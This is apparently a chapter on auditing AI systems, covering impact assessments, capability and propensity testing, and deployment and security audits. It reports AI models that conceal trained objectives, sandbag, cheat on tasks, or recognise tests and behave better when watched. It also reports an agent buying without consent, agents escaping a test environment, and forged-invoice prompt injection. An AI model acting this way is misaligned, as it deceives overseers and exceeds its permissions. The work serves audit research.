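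An impact auditor also has to choose a measure of fairness. Mökander and colleagues point out that statistical definitions of fairness are often mutually exclusive. If 60 per cent of claimants in one region qualify for the benefit and 40 per cent in another, a system that makes no errors will have the same error rate in both regions but different approval rates. Mökander and colleagues don't think an audit can settle disagreements over which measure to use, but it can make the choice visible so that people can debate it. This works best if the auditor names the measure before seeing the results.

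In Impact-AI, an interview-based method by Züger and colleagues, an outside auditor examines a system that is already in use. The auditor tailors the interview questions to the project, covering how people run it, how they expect it to achieve its aims, the characteristics of its model and data, and its social, environmental and economic effects. The auditor then rates the findings against a catalogue of criteria and summarizes them in an overview that the public can debate.

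The criteria draw on earlier work about AI in the public interest. Project leaders should explain publicly why AI serves the public better than the alternatives, give affected people meaningful influence over the design, and let third parties check that the system works as intended. The benefits department would therefore have to explain why it chose this system over, say, hiring more officers, a question that wouldn't come up in a test of the model's accuracy.

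Züger and colleagues developed the method with non-governmental organisations, mainly for projects that claim to do good, although auditors can apply it to others. It does not certify systems or check legal compliance. Interviews are a weak way to find unequal error rates, because staff cannot report a difference between typed and handwritten records if they have never measured it. The method also begins after deployment, when some claimants may already have lost money. These are good reasons to test error rates by group before release and keep the interviews for questions that auditors cannot answer with test data.

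### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a description of the setting to calculate a numerical score. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for every project within its scope (Government of Canada, 2025). The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients or support those decisions, so it includes tools that only advise an officer.

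The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Several concern the affected population. Officials must say whether the programme serves equity-denied groups, how reversible the decision's effects are and how long they could last. They also rate the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and say whether the training and testing data represent the clients.

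The right-hand column below gives illustrative scores for the disability benefit system. The online questionnaire would calculate the real ones from the individual answers.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Disability benefit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
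| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **92** |

The impact score is high because the decision calls for judgement, can affect a person's income for years and is difficult to reverse. The data score reflects the use of personal medical information and unstructured text, and the algorithm score reflects a model whose reasoning is hard to explain.

The raw score is 92 out of 169, or 54 per cent. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) 26 to 50, Level III (high) 51 to 75 and Level IV (very high) 76 to 100. The system is therefore at Level III, unless the department qualifies for a reduction in its score.

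A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points can deduct 15 per cent from its raw score. It earns these points for measures such as consulting affected groups, keeping audit trails and giving people a way to challenge decisions. The maximum is 77 points, so the department needs at least 62. With 62 points, the score falls from 92 to 78.2, or 46 per cent, and the system moves down to Level II. With 61 points, it stays at Level III. One consultation could therefore lower the system's level without making a wrongful refusal any less severe.

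The department must meet stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement in decisions at higher levels. Its duties at every level include legal consultation, testing and monitoring of outcomes, and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

Published results from older versions of the questionnaire show how requirements differed between the two lowest levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* place a system that helps manage Employment Insurance work at Level I, which did not require peer review, notice to clients or analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics. The immigration department had a system at Level II (IRCC, 2023), so it had to consult at least one expert and publish the review or a plain-language summary.

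The scores are hard to compare over time. The Employment Insurance system at Level I had a raw score of 30. Another system, which picks out Employment Insurance claims likely to need recalculation, had a raw score of only 27 but was placed at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's results. If the percentage bands were the same, the maximum score must have been higher for the first system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since expanded the questionnaire, which had 51 risk questions in an earlier edition. Its team calls the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Regular revision is sensible for a new instrument, but it means anyone who cites a score should also give the version.

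A more serious weakness is that officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can make the risk look lower than it is. If the benefits department knew so little about its data that it lost ten risk points, its raw score would fall to 82, or 49 per cent, and the system would be at Level II. An auditor should look at the unknown answers first and recalculate the score with the highest option for each.

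Departments also complete the questionnaire themselves. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), which draws on impact assessments in fields such as the environment and human rights, warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical measures. Canada's process reduces the risk of self-assessment somewhat by requiring departments to publish the results and be ready to supply evidence for their answers. That gives an outside auditor specific statements to check, which is more than most companies provide.

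The risk questions leave two gaps in the description of the affected population. Officials report the proportion of clients to whom the system will apply but not the number, so the answer can be the same for a programme with 200 clients and one with two million. They also answer only yes or no to whether the system will connect to other IT systems, so their answers could fail to show that the housing agency relies on the benefit decision.

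### Effects that pass between components

Even a careful description of the whole application may not explain how it goes wrong. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that most audits examine either a model on its own or a finished application from the outside. Both approaches can miss what happens between the components. Neumann and Singh call the accumulation of effects from one component to the next a "cascade".

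Their example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The software retrieves recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside company's AI service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a crisis response, and the employer ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Every component may have done roughly what its maker intended. A test of the language model alone would miss the error, because the model's reply was appropriate for a person in crisis and the misclassification happened earlier.

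The disability benefit system could have a similar problem. Suppose one component converts scanned records into text correctly for 98 per cent of files, another summarises the text correctly 97 per cent of the time, and a third makes the right recommendation from a correct summary 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three steps succeed in about 90 per cent of cases (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95). Each component might pass a test that requires 95 per cent accuracy, even though about one file in ten contains an error.

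The true figure could be better or worse than the product of the separate accuracy rates. The summariser might correct obvious misreadings, or it might turn a smudged date into a confident statement that the claimant recovered last year. Someone has to test the components together to find out.

A test of the whole application would show how many recommendations are wrong. Neumann and Singh accept that application audits can detect such effects, but argue that these audits often cannot identify the cause. This matters when different organisations control different components. The department may see only its own settings, while a supplier sees only the document reader and the model's developer sees only the model. If the supplier changes how the reader handles handwriting, recommendations for rural claimants could become worse without the department or the developer knowing why. Open access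 to the model's parameters would not help much, since the fault is in the document reader.

Agents make the problem harder because they can choose tools while they work. An auditor may test one sequence of components, and the agent may use a different one the next day.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is still limited. Neumann and Singh draw on existing literature and hypothetical examples, and they report no experiment in which a cascade audit found a harm that an ordinary application audit missed. They present cascade audits as a complement to existing methods and suggest research on, for example, tracing data through each component and evaluating a system under different configurations, but they do not estimate what cascade audits would cost.

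To show why the amount of testing matters, the table gives a rough count of the configurations an auditor would have to test if each component had a standard setting and one alternative, such as an older and a newer version of the document reader.

| What the auditor tests | 6 components | 10 components |
|---|---|---|
| The standard system and each alternative separately | 7 | 11 |
| The same, plus every pair of alternatives | 22 | 56 |
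| Every possible combination | 64 | 1,024 |

If an officer spends five minutes checking each of 1,000 sample claims per configuration, the option with the fewest configurations takes about 580 hours for six components. Adding every pair raises this to about 1,830 hours, and testing every combination takes about 5,330. Automated checking would reduce the time but add another component that could make mistakes. The auditor would also need cooperation from every supplier, some of whom will regard their settings as trade secrets. Neumann and Singh also note that publishing a system's safety instructions could help attackers get round them.

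Keeping a record of what each component receives and passes on takes much less work than testing every combination in advance. With such records, an auditor can trace a wrongful refusal back to the step where the error entered. The department could require them in its contracts with suppliers, although they would contain medical information and need their own protection.

Tracing only works once someone has noticed an error, so it can't replace advance testing where mistakes are hard to reverse. For the benefit system, the pairs of components most worth testing are those that could turn a valid claim into a refusal, starting with the document reader and the summariser on handwritten records. Testing many more combinations would be easier to justify if the department later let the system stop payments without an officer's approval. A tool that only decides which officer receives a file would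 rarely need more than the records used for tracing.

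## Testing what the system can do and tends to do

An officer can check a benefit recommendation against the claimant's medical records, but an auditor has no such record to show whether a payments agent would send money to a thief. The auditor has to create the situation and see what the agent does. Evaluations of this kind test both an AI system's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do).

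What a system can do and what it tends to do need separate tests. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, points out that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. A model with middling scores on general benchmarks may still readily help with a cyberattack. Vanschoren would reserve the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that someone intends to use in a high-risk field. A capability threshold alone could miss the payments agent, because its model may be far from the best available and still act on a forged invoice.

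### From a concern to a score

The auditor first describes the behaviour precisely enough for two people to agree on whether it happened. For example, "the agent orders a payment to an account that appears only in hidden text in an invoice" is precise enough, but "the agent is vulnerable to fraud" is too vague. The auditor also records the model version, system prompt, tools and approval limit, since changing any of them could change the result.

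The next step is elicitation, or drawing the behaviour out. Suppose the auditor also wants to know whether the model could find security flaws in the company's accounting software. The auditor can reword the request, add worked examples, or run a program that searches for the most effective wording. Tools such as a code interpreter, or a second copy of the model that checks each step, may also help. The strongest method is usually fine-tuning on examples of the task. Sharkey and colleagues treat the result as an approximate upper limit on what prompting alone could achieve. The result can also help a developer decide whether to let customers fine-tune the model.

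Fine-tuning is more useful for testing capabilities than propensities. If an auditor trains the agent to obey hidden text and it then pays the thief, the result mostly reflects that training. To measure a propensity, the auditor tests the system as the company will use it and varies the circumstances, such as the length of the invoice, its language, and whether the supplier is new or familiar.

The auditor should set the scoring rule before seeing any results. If the agent orders a payment of £40,000 and the £500 approval limit blocks it, no money moves, but the agent has still obeyed the thief. A test of what the agent tends to do should count that as a failure, though a test of the whole application could reasonably count it as a success for the limit.

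### What one success or many failures can prove

One clear success proves that a system has a capability, but repeated failure does not prove that it lacks one, because a better prompt or tool might have worked. Propensities are even harder to establish. Sharkey and colleagues argue that an auditor would have to observe the system in every setting, or at least a representative sample, and the number of possible settings is enormous.

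| Result | Conclusion about capability | Conclusion about propensity |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs at least once | The system can do it | The system does it in at least one setting; one case does not give the rate |
| The behaviour never occurs | The system did not do it with the methods tried | The rate is probably low in settings like those tested |

When a test finds no failures, statistics can put an upper bound on the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, and for large n it is close to 3 divided by n. If the agent handles 3,000 forged invoices without making a wrongful payment, the upper bound is about 0.1 per cent. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out one failure in every thousand attempts.

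| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A rate that would be acceptable for a small company may therefore be unacceptable for a popular chatbot, even if both use the same model and rely on the same test results.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. If the auditor wrote 30 invoices and ran each one 100 times, the agent might respond to every copy of the same invoice in the same way. If it always did, the test would contain only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1 to 9.5 per cent.

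The trials must also resemble real use. If 5 per cent of the company's invoices are handwritten and the test included none, the results set no limit on the failure rate for handwritten invoices, and the overall rate could be as high as 5.1 per cent. Thieves make this problem worse because they don't send a random sample of invoices. They keep changing a forgery until it works, so a bound calculated for ordinary invoices is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

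### What different kinds of access allow

Deeper access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently than sending more queries does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access in the table below.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to the auditor's own inputs | Standard test sets, handwritten attacks, automated trial and error |
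| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | The model's parameters and internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune it | Attacks that use the model's own calculations, study of its internal structure, fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Review of methods and data, and tests aimed at what the developer left out |

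White-box attacks are more efficient because the auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output. An auditor with black-box access has to estimate this from many queries, or develop an attack on another model and hope it also works on the system being audited. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on openly available models.

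Fine-tuning can expose abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. A developer who plans to release a model's parameters, or who fears that someone will steal them, needs to know whether fine-tuning could undo that model's safety training, and black-box queries cannot establish this.

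Outside-the-box access can help an auditor decide what to test. If the payments model's developer has already tested English invoices thoroughly, an auditor who can read the results can spend the time on other languages. The auditor may also be able to use training data to explain a failure they have found.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms at the developer's offices, legal duties like those of financial auditors, and connections through which auditors can run white-box methods without copying the parameters. They think such measures could reduce the risk to a level comparable with that of existing practices. Designing a connection that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem, partly because some internal information would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters.

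### Evidence from inside the model

The best argument for white-box access is that it might eventually support a claim that a system lacks a capability. The evidence would come from interpretability research, which studies how a neural network works internally.

Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can compare the answers the model gives conservative and liberal users but can't try every question. A white-box auditor can train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to those views.

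This is stronger evidence than a set of similar answers, but a better classifier might still find the information in a form that the simple one missed. Recent experiments allow a direct comparison between interpretability and other methods because the researchers gave models something to hide.

### Blind searches for hidden behaviour

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were rewarded, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access searched for the objective without knowing what it was. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

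Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. Still, the result shows that people can uncover an objective a model was trained to conceal. But the teams had a real hidden objective to find, whereas an auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) dealt with that difficulty by including models that did not sandbag (conceal an ability during a test). One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three did not, but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could mislead an auditor. A second group had to work out which models were sandbagging.

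These auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts, but the odd habits caused false alarms.

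The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

Training was much more successful at restoring the hidden abilities. Training on a single correct example of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance, but training on a different task did not restore the abilities. Training on the task also sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging.

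A capability audit may only need to restore a model's performance. An auditor who wants to know how well a model could find security flaws can fine-tune it on an example and measure the result, without deciding whether it had been sandbagging. This is a good reason to give capability auditors fine-tuning access. But Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificially restricted models may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms because of goals it acquired in training. They also used only one team of auditors and built both sandbagging models from the same base model, so the experiment doesn't establish a general detection rate.

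### Automated auditors

Human auditors are slow and can't repeat a blind search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

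| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied passages of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus an attempt to push the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

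The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in one group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points among models trained more strongly not to confess. In the honesty experiment, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

This does not contradict Casper and colleagues, because an auditor with white-box access can also use black-box tools and choose whichever works. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on today's interpretability tools alone. The best black-box tools also require more control over the text entering the model than an ordinary chat window provides.

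The problem was partly that the agent used its evidence poorly. In two thirds of the runs where it could give the target plain text to continue, it never did. In another case, the hidden behaviour was to write code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. An interpretability tool detected internal features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

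Success also depended on how the researchers had created the target model. Averaged across tools, the agent identified 51.3 per cent of hidden behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent in the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that hides something without having been trained to. These rates also seem to overstate how well the agent would do in practice, because it was allowed ten guesses and a real auditor would have to work out which one was right. An automated search that finds nothing is therefore weak grounds for approving a model, but a behaviour that it finds and an auditor can reproduce is useful evidence.

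### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. But a language model may behave better than usual if it recognises a test, as a person may when they know an inspector is watching. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured evaluation awareness in a study published in September 2025, using the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that awareness rose from 2 per cent early in one experimental training run to 20.6 per cent late in the run. Later work by OpenAI and Apollo found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight over the course of training meant to improve their capabilities. A developer can therefore make its model harder to test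 without intending to.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most if it changes the model's behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model's propensities match what its developers want. A test that doesn't account for evaluation awareness may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

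Discarding the affected trials only partly solves the problem. If the payments agent has no failures in 3,000 trials but mentions being tested in 20.6 per cent of them, discarding those leaves 2,382 trials and raises the upper bound only from 0.10 to 0.13 per cent. But *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. At 80 per cent, only 600 trials would remain, and the bound would be 0.5 per cent.

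Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It may also be most likely to recognise the scenarios that offer a real opportunity to misbehave, which would leave mostly harmless scenarios in the remaining trials.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models recognize tests by showing them transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which was which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families studied, the newest model scored highest.

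Small choices in the method affected these scores. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings, enough to change the ranking of the tested models. Testing a model on questions chosen for another could also underestimate its ability by up to 0.08, more than the gap between some of the models.

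The experiment shows what models can recognise when asked, which is probably an upper limit on what they notice unprompted. It doesn't show whether they act on what they recognise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability (2026)*, which replicated evaluation awareness in 37 open models, argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

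More realistic tests should help, but realism is hard to achieve. One approach is for auditors to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that differences between model families remained detectable even when they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. With white-box access, auditors can also suppress the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

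Developers can also weaken a test by training their models to pass it. Apollo Research warns that this can happen unintentionally. A developer that keeps only the versions that pass may select those best at deceiving the auditor. Keeping some tests secret reduces the problem if auditors use them rarely, because each published result gives the developer another chance to select for passing.

### When the score depends on how auditors treat cheating

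A model can also distort a capability measurement by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR had access to the model's full written reasoning and to a version without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

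METR was trying to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on the treatment of cheating. R&D World reports three versions:

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
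| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Counting cheating as failure measures how far the model gets within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have managed the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it may be unable to do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. That left too little evidence about long tasks, which made the confidence interval very wide.

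METR said it considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Publishing only the first would have complied with its usual rule and made GPT-5.6 Sol look roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. An auditor who needs a better estimate could close the loopholes and run the tasks again. The cheating is also evidence of what the model tends to do, which may matter more than the time horizon to a company choosing a payments agent. The company would still need its own test, because a model that exploits loopholes in programming tasks won't necessarily do so when it handles invoices.

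### The risk of drawing out dangerous abilities

Better elicitation gives auditors more reliable results, but it can also create the danger that they are looking for. An auditor who fine-tunes a model to find out how well it could attack computer networks may end up with a better attacker, and someone could steal it. Even a written description of a successful method could help a criminal. Sharkey and colleagues compare such work to gain-of-function research in biology, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities in order to study them. They propose three safeguards:

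- Auditors should assess the risks of an experiment beforehand and go ahead only if the benefits justify them.
- Anyone who performs certain dangerous experiments should need official certification.
- Auditors should control who receives the results. They should be able to report to regulators without necessarily telling the developer or other scientists.

When auditors restrict their results, developers cannot easily fix weaknesses they don't know about, and other researchers cannot check secret findings. For most dangerous abilities, an auditor could tell the developer what the model did while withholding the exact method from the public.

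Sharkey and colleagues wanted these requirements to apply only to models much larger than those of 2023, so as not to slow a young field. They expected the danger to grow as systems came closer to copying themselves or deceiving their evaluators. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a testing environment in 2026 is a good reason to apply the safeguards to the most capable models now. A company that tests an invoice assistant with fake accounts and no bank connection hardly needs official certification.

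They also argue that a dangerous evaluation is hardly worth running unless a bad result has consequences. A developer could write software that stops training automatically if a model fails a particular test. The company with the payments agent could decide in advance that if the agent makes even one payment to an account given in hidden text, it will need approval for every payment after that.

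## Checking which tools and access the system has

If a person had to approve every payment, a forged invoice would have to fool both that person and the agent, even though the agent's model would be unchanged. A change in access can also create a risk, for example when a company connects a new tool to a model that passed all its tests without that tool.

According to Sharkey and colleagues, deployment auditors check whether people are deliberately giving a system too much access, while security auditors check whether it could get too much without anyone intending it. For example, a deployment auditor would ask why the payments agent needs to read all the company's files, and a security auditor would check those files for an administrator's password that someone left there.

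### Four sources of affordances

A system's distribution is how many people it interacts with and how far other organisations have built it into their own systems. Sharkey and colleagues worry most about sudden jumps in distribution, which may have unexpected consequences. Stolen and leaked copies count too, so distribution can grow without any decision by the developer.

Actuators, interfaces and scaffolding connect a system's outputs to devices, people or other software. An actuator is a device such as a robot arm. An interface can be a bank's payment system or a screen that a person reads. In a scaffolding design called Tree of Thought, one model proposes possible next steps in a problem, another judges them, and the software continues with the most promising. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues thought AI systems were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolding, but expected slightly better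 ones to do so. An auditor who approved a scaffolding program for an older model therefore can't assume the program is safe with a newer one.

Training can also provide affordances. Offline training uses data the developer collected beforehand, so it provides few. In online training, the system acts in an environment and learns from the results, so it may be able to reach real people or websites long before its release.

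Guardrails limit the other three sources. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion added a filter to block sexually explicit pictures, but it worked only partly. A guardrail might require an agent to get a person's permission before going online, spending money, running code or starting new copies of itself.

### Going through a deployment audit

A deployment auditor needs to know who will get access to the system, when, and what they can do with it. Customers who can fine-tune a model, rewrite its system prompt or replace its retrieval database can change its capabilities, so the developer's test results may not apply to their version.

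| Form of access | What users can usually change | What the developer can do if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use by the developer's own staff | Prompts, tools and sometimes the safeguards | Stop every run it knows about |
| Trial by selected testers | Prompts | Close accounts or withdraw the model |
| Public product on the developer's servers | Prompts | The same, though many people may rely on the product by then |
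| Fine-tuning service | Prompts and part of what the model has learned | Inspect customers' training data or close accounts |
| Published weights (the model's trained parameters) | Everything | Warn people, but not recall the copies |

Sharkey and colleagues recommend releasing a system in stages, for example to trusted evaluators first and the public last, with a deployment audit before each new stage. Each stage has to last long enough to reveal problems. Suppose a system fails harmfully in one conversation in 10,000, and each of 500 testers has one conversation a day. A one-week trial would cover 3,500 conversations and have only about a 30 per cent chance of revealing the failure. The developer would need about 60 days for a 95 per cent chance, and even that might not be enough if the testers are more careful than the public or have no interest in misusing the system.

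A developer can also be wrong about who has access during a stage. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. Within days, the company was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access through an outside vendor's environment, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). An auditor who read only the list of approved customers would not have learned about the vendor's environment, which a security audit should check.

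The developer's own staff usually get access before anyone else, often with fewer restrictions. An audit that begins with the public launch misses this period, and some models are never released publicly. To cover internal use, the auditor should ask for a list of every place a model runs with tools, along with who can start a run, which safeguards are off and who watches the results.

Publishing a model's weights calls for the most caution because the developer cannot undo it. Anyone with a copy can remove the filters, train the model further and connect it to new tools, including ones not yet invented. The auditor therefore has to consider the model's absolute capabilities rather than what it can do with today's tools. Sharkey and colleagues would allow publication only if a deployment audit demonstrates that the risks are small. If auditors applied this rule to every model, independent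 researchers would lose some of the deep access that open weights give them and that they rarely get to commercial systems. The rule is easier to justify for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

Even if a developer hasn't published a model, it may struggle to find every copy. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set out to shut down the family of research models mainly responsible. Its staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work with those models, but on 29 July they found another version still running, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Sharkey and colleagues had recommended that developers track and secure all copies of highly capable models. An auditor can test whether a developer tracks its copies by asking it to list every copy of a chosen model, then searching for others.

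### An office agent with email, files and payments

Stix and colleagues suggest deciding which affordances a system should have by asking whether the task requires each one and considering every action it could make possible. They suggest then using permissions to limit each affordance to the minimum the task requires, which computer security specialists call the principle of least privilege.

Suppose the company now wants its payments agent to answer suppliers' questions as well as pay their invoices. It plans to give the agent an email account and access to the shared file store, the payment system and a web browser. The next table applies the steps to each.

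| Affordance | Does the task require it? | What else could it make possible? | Permission to grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes, since invoices and questions arrive by email | Sending confidential files to strangers, opening accounts on other services | Read the invoice mailbox; write only to known suppliers |
| Files | Only contracts and purchase orders | Reading salaries, changing a supplier's bank details | Read two folders; change nothing |
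| Payments | Yes | Paying a thief, emptying the account in small amounts | Pay known suppliers up to £500 at a time and £5,000 a day |
| Web browser | No | Uploading files, obtaining further tools | None; remove it |

The daily limit is necessary because the agent could otherwise get round the £500 limit by splitting payments. It could send a thief £40,000 in 80 payments within minutes if the thief's account were on the supplier list. With the daily limit, this would take eight days. The most the company can lose is roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. If a manager reads the payment log once a week, that is £35,000. Reading it every day reduces the figure to £5,000, without any change to the agent.

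The auditor should also consider the permissions together, because two that are fairly safe separately can be risky in combination. For example, an agent that can both read confidential files and send email could send one supplier the prices in another supplier's contract, even within the limits in the table. The company could prevent this by letting the agent open only the files of the supplier it is writing to.

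Stix and colleagues also ask decision-makers to weigh the benefits of reduced human oversight against its risks. Suppose the company receives 200 invoices a month, 30 of them above £500, and checking one takes three minutes. Checking them all takes ten hours, and checking only the larger ones takes an hour and a half. Whether saving eight and a half hours a month is worth risking up to £5,000 a day depends on how the agent performed in the tests with forged invoices, so a decision about permissions still relies on evidence about propensities.

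To guard against the manipulation that Stix and colleagues fear from future systems, the company could send every request for new access to a manager who doesn't work with the agent and knows what its task requires.

Limits on an agent's permissions also need to be enforced outside the model. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option, and it made a purchase without asking, even though OpenAI had trained it to get consent before buying anything. If the £500 limit is only written in the system prompt, it works only if the agent obeys it, whereas a payment system that rejects larger orders enforces the limit whatever the agent does. The auditor can check whether the payment system enforces the limit by submitting an order for £501 from the agent's account in a test copy of that system.

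Tight limits also make a system less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen them as AI improves. An auditor should therefore record the reason for each limit. A manager who wants to raise the £500 limit will then know that it protects against forged invoices, and can ask whether the agent has become better at detecting them.

### Going through a security audit

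Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as freely as if they had been published. Sharkey and colleagues call for "military-grade" protection of advanced systems, background checks for people with high levels of access, and tests in which specialists try to break in. It is more useful for an auditor to specify which attackers the protection should stop. RAND, a US research organisation, set out five security levels for this purpose in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. An auditor can then report that a developer has reached level 3 but not level 4, which is more informative for a regulator than a report that the developer is "secure".

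A test environment also needs protection, because evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities. The auditor should check what the system can reach, both directly and through other services. A computer without an internet connection is not isolated if it can send requests to a second computer that has one.

Several barriers are safer than one only if they don't fail together. Suppose each of two barriers fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on about one day in 10,000. If both barriers rely on the same software, they could fail together as often as one day in 100. Even the figure of one in 10,000 is too low for an agent that searches for weaknesses, since it may start on the second barrier as soon as it gets past the first. OpenAI's technical report recommends overlapping controls that work independently to prevent, detect and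 limit an intrusion.

A system's resistance to misuse depends on both the model and the service around it. Auditors can try to get past the system's filters with evasive requests or instructions hidden in documents. Sharkey and colleagues expect filters to stop most such attempts but not all, so they also recommend identity checks on customers, monitoring of use, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. The developer should decide whether a deployment audit or a security audit covers the identity checks and monitoring.

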